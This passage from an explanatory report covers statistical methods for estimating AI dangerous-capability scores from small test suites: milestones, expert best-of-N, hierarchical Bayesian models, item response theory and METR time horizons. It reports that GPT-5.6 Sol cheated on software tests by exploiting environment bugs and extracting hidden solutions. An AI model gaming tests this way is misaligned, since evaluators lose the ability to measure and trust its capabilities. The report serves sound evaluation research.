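A developer with 40 expert-written items can rarely get 400. It can still divide its budget better, give credit for partial progress, or fit a statistical model that combines evidence from many items. All of these can reduce sampling error, but most require an added assumption, such as that a task has only one route to success. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be precise but far from the true value.

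### New items or more runs

Repeated runs reduce only part of the variance, so testers would always prefer new items if these were free. Suppose instead that writing an item costs a and each run costs r. A budget B then pays for B/(a + Kr) items with K runs each, and the variance is smallest when

K = √[(V_runs/V_items) × (a/r)].

V_runs is the average run-to-run variance, and V_items is the variance between items in the model's chance of success. If difficulty is evenly spread, V_runs is twice V_items.

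As an illustration, take a budget of $100,000 and a cost of $2,000 to write and check each item. The standard errors are in percentage points:

| Runs per item | Items, at $50 a run | Standard error | Items, at $500 a run | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 7.2 | 40 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 46 | 5.5 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 40 | 5.0 | 15 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 28 | 5.6 | 5 | 13.3 |

The best number of runs per item is nine when a run costs $50 and three when it costs $500. Three is a good choice at either price, since the extra runs at $50 gain only half a point. Luettgau and colleagues report that solving a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, so the higher price is realistic for long tasks.

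Repeated runs help less if the model gets consistent results on each task. Luettgau and colleagues found that on most GAIA tasks, models either passed all ten runs or failed all ten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this split, V_runs is at most half of V_items, and the best number of runs falls to four or five at $50 and one at $500.

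The calculation also changes if the developer will reuse the items. Spreading the writing cost over ten models brings it to $200 per item for each model, and the best number of runs per item, at $50 a run, falls from nine to three. But few hard suites stay useful for that long. If a developer has tested only part of an existing benchmark, the remaining items cost nothing to write, so it should run each of them once before repeating any.

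### Partial credit through milestones

Complete runs of a long task provide little information if the model almost always fails. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided each task into milestones that the model had to pass in order, started it from a prepared state before each one, and multiplied the success rates:

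P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_k−1).

Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each 20% of the time. It would complete the whole task 0.16% of the time, so a test with 40 runs of the whole task would have a 94% chance of showing no successes. Forty runs of each milestone would produce about eight successes per milestone. The product of the four rates would have a typical error of about two-thirds of the true value, which is small enough to distinguish 0.16% from 5%. The total effort would be similar if each milestone takes about a quarter of the effort of the whole task.

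The method can also produce very low upper bounds. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that, from these results, the original method put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. If a model had instead failed 40 runs of the whole task, a similar Bayesian calculation would give a bound of about 8.6%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that a model must pass all four milestones.

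In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could solve each task at least occasionally, so the researchers could compare the milestone estimates, based on 100 runs per milestone, with the success rate in 100 complete runs.

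When a complete run counted as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one task out of ten. When any run with the right final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven, and the milestone estimate was too low every time. On the puzzle trail, the model succeeded in 79% of complete runs, but the estimate was 39%. The method misses solutions that skip a milestone or take the steps in a different order.

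Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, and an attacker needs only the final result. Multiplying the success rates for each milestone can also give too low an estimate if success at different milestones has a common cause. Suppose a model passes both milestones of a task whenever it chooses the right approach, which it does 10% of the time. Separate tests would give 10% for each milestone and a product of 1%, although the model completes the task 10% of the time. Milestones are useful for tracking progress and finding where a model gets stuck, but a low product is not enough to rule out a capability.

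### Help from an expert

For tasks that a model can't solve even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues used a method called *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and testers sort them by how probable the model considers them. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

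1/(i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. It shrinks because an expert who has to search further down the list is giving the model more help.

However, the factor can never exceed 1/2, even on a step where every continuation would work. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task with eight milestones, in which the model repeatedly doubles a number and submits the result. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true rates.

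The method can still show what a model can do with expert guidance, and it can elicit rare behaviour that ordinary runs would miss. It's unsuitable for estimating how often the model succeeds alone, and it takes a lot of expert time. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting techniques for simulating rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, but they didn't test any.

Testers can also give partial credit by measuring the size of an improvement. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked their gains and found they were noise. Two newer models made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. A graded score contains more information than a pass or fail, but testers still have to repeat the measurement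 when improvements are this small.

### Borrowing strength between groups

Testers often want separate scores for different kinds of item, such as types of target in a cyber suite. Scoring each group separately gives noisy results, while a single overall score hides real differences. A hierarchical Bayesian model compromises through *partial pooling*. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, with small groups' estimates moving furthest.

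A simplified version shows the mechanism. If the groups' true rates vary around the average with variance τ², and a group's score has sampling variance s², the estimate for that group is

w × group score + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Suppose the average solve rate across groups is 50%, the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the model solves every item in one group. With five items in that group, w, the weight on the group's own score, is 0.31 and the estimate is 66%. With 50 items, w is 0.82 and the estimate is 91%.

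In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues use a fuller model. For a group j with n_j items and a true success rate of p_j, it is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) = θ_j

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ).

The first line describes the random variation in the number of correct answers. The second converts the success rate into log-odds, which keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%. The third has the groups' log-odds vary around a common average, μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The analyst chooses priors for μ and σ, and software estimates all the quantities together.

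Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the estimates for the two groups.

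This doesn't test the claim that the method is reliable with fewer than 20 results, because both groups have more than a thousand items and pooling hardly changes their scores. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are better evidence that hierarchical models work for small test suites, because the true rates were known.

### When the prior decides the answer

A suite with only a few small groups contains little information about how much the groups really differ (σ), so the result can depend mostly on the prior for σ. The HiBayES example uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. Under this prior, a group is unlikely to differ from the average by more than about five percentage points. Coding and reasoning differed by much more, but the example had thousands of items, which were enough to override the prior.

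Suppose a model taking a small test suite solves 9 of 20 items in one group and 17 of 20 in another. By a rough calculation, a prior that strongly favors similar success rates across groups could shrink the gap from 40 percentage points to about two. A developer could then report that the model is about equally good at two types of attack, when that conclusion came mainly from the assumption built into the prior.

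Luettgau and colleagues respond to this common criticism that a prior is an explicit choice, so other researchers can examine and challenge it. Results from related models can also justify a prior. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking that results simulated from them are plausible. This defence is reasonable, but developers should also repeat the analysis with several priors, because if the verdict changes, the data haven't settled the question.

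Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is harder to defend. Two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's, but a very small test gives such a wide interval that this can easily happen by chance. With a uniform prior, 2 successes on 4 items give an interval of 15% to 85%. A model that scores 75% on 400 items has an interval of about 71% to 79%, so the two would count as equivalent even though the first model's true rate could be as low as 15%.

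### One scale for items and models

*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, place items and test-takers on one scale. In a common version, each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which determines how sharply success depends on ability. A model with ability θ solves the item with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. Testers estimate abilities and difficulties from many models' results on many items. They can then compare two models that took different items, provided enough other results connect them.

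An item provides the most information about a model's ability when its outcome is hardest to predict. Its information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success and a is how sharply that probability changes with ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows this for 40 items of equal difficulty with a = 1, which means that each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

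| Ability above the items' difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of ability | Items needed to match the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.32 | 40 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 | 51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.49 | 95 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.74 | 221 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.19 | 566 |

For a model that scores 95%, the 40 items give no more information about ability than seven well-matched ones would. A score's standard error is smallest near 0% and 100%, as shown earlier, but the score also hardly changes there when ability changes. The ability of a model that scores 5% is just as hard to estimate, because it is far below the items' difficulty.

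Testers can save runs with *adaptive testing*, which skips items that the model would almost certainly pass or fail. They start with items of middling difficulty, then choose harder or easier ones depending on the results. The savings depend on having a large bank of items with known difficulties, which few organisations have for dangerous capabilities. Estimating those difficulties requires results from many models, and secrecy limits how many models anyone can test.

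The assumption of a single scale may also fail. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on FrontierCyber didn't follow the predicted tiers. An item response model would estimate difficulty from results instead of expert predictions, but a new AI model with an unusual mix of skills could still fail easy items and solve hard ones. If testers skip the hard items after the model fails a few easy ones, they could miss its successes on hard items, which matter most in a dangerous-capability test.

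### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses a similar curve but takes difficulty from people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks and uses estimates for others. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, t. The curve can be written as

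P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Every task helps to determine the curve, so METR doesn't need many tasks at exactly the length where the model succeeds half the time.

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow, so the horizon is sensitive to small errors in measured success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. Near the middle of the curve, a 10-point change in success rates moves the horizon by a factor of two.

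Extrapolating the curve is risky. Opus 4.5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR has run short of long tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

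METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that interval covers about 19 months of progress. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Running each of those tasks six times gives 30 results, but still from only five tasks.

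The lower limit of the interval is more reliable than the upper limit, because many tasks shorter than 8.5 hours support it, while the upper limit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR can therefore say with some confidence that Mythos Preview handles tasks of several hours, but it can't use this suite to show that the model falls short of a threshold such as 40 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and by September it had added no newer model to its public tracker.

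### Is sampling error the smaller problem?

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The Decoder reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. METR did not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the lower end.

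In this case, the systematic error was clearly larger than the sampling error, and running the same tasks again would not have removed it. The shortage of long tasks probably made the systematic error worse. With five tasks in the longest group, a scoring decision about one of them changes that group's success rate by 20 points. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, even a 10-point change across the tasks would double the horizon.

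Weak prompting causes the opposite error. METR (2024) advises testers to use the best-performing version of a model and its tools, and to check that it isn't noticeably worse at basic agent skills than earlier models. METR now chooses and adjusts the set-up on a small group of development tasks, then measures performance on a separate, larger set. This avoids choosing a set-up that scored well on the test items only by luck, but a developer with 40 items may be reluctant to set aside ten for development.

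The number of attempts causes a similar problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success over many attempts is often difficult to estimate directly. An interval for pass@1 can therefore be correct and still mislead readers about what a persistent attacker could do.

Leaked answers raise scores, but sometimes by less than the sampling error. NIST traced three Cybench answers to the internet. Marking them wrong would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, while the 95% interval for a score near 50% on 40 items extends about 15 points either side.

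Adding items can make an interval more misleading if the systematic error remains. Suppose a model would solve 60% of similar items with good prompting, but weak prompting reduces its expected score to 50%. For independent items with one run each:

| Items | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.9 points | 12.7 points | 76% |
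| 160 | 4.0 points | 10.8 points | 28% |
| 640 | 2.0 points | 10.2 points | 0.1% |

The larger tests are slightly more accurate, but their intervals are much more likely to exclude the true value. With 40 items, sampling error and underestimation are of similar size, and both deserve attention. With 640 items, the developer would do better to spend its money on prompting. A safety buffer can help only if the developer has some idea how large the underestimation is.

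The tasks may also be unrepresentative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, because benchmarks favour self-contained work that software can score. METR's researchers found partial support for this, since models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. But a hacking task may have a clear goal and an automatic sign of success, so the gap could be smaller for some dangerous capabilities than for office work.

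Developers still need an interval to tell whether a prompting problem that changes the score by 10 points is large compared with noise, and whether a fix has worked. They can test for the main systematic errors by varying one choice at a time, such as the prompt, the token budget or the scoring of suspicious runs, and reporting each result with its own interval.

METR also gave a separate, wider range for its overall judgement in a November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a benchmark index suggested that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was close to double, but it said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.
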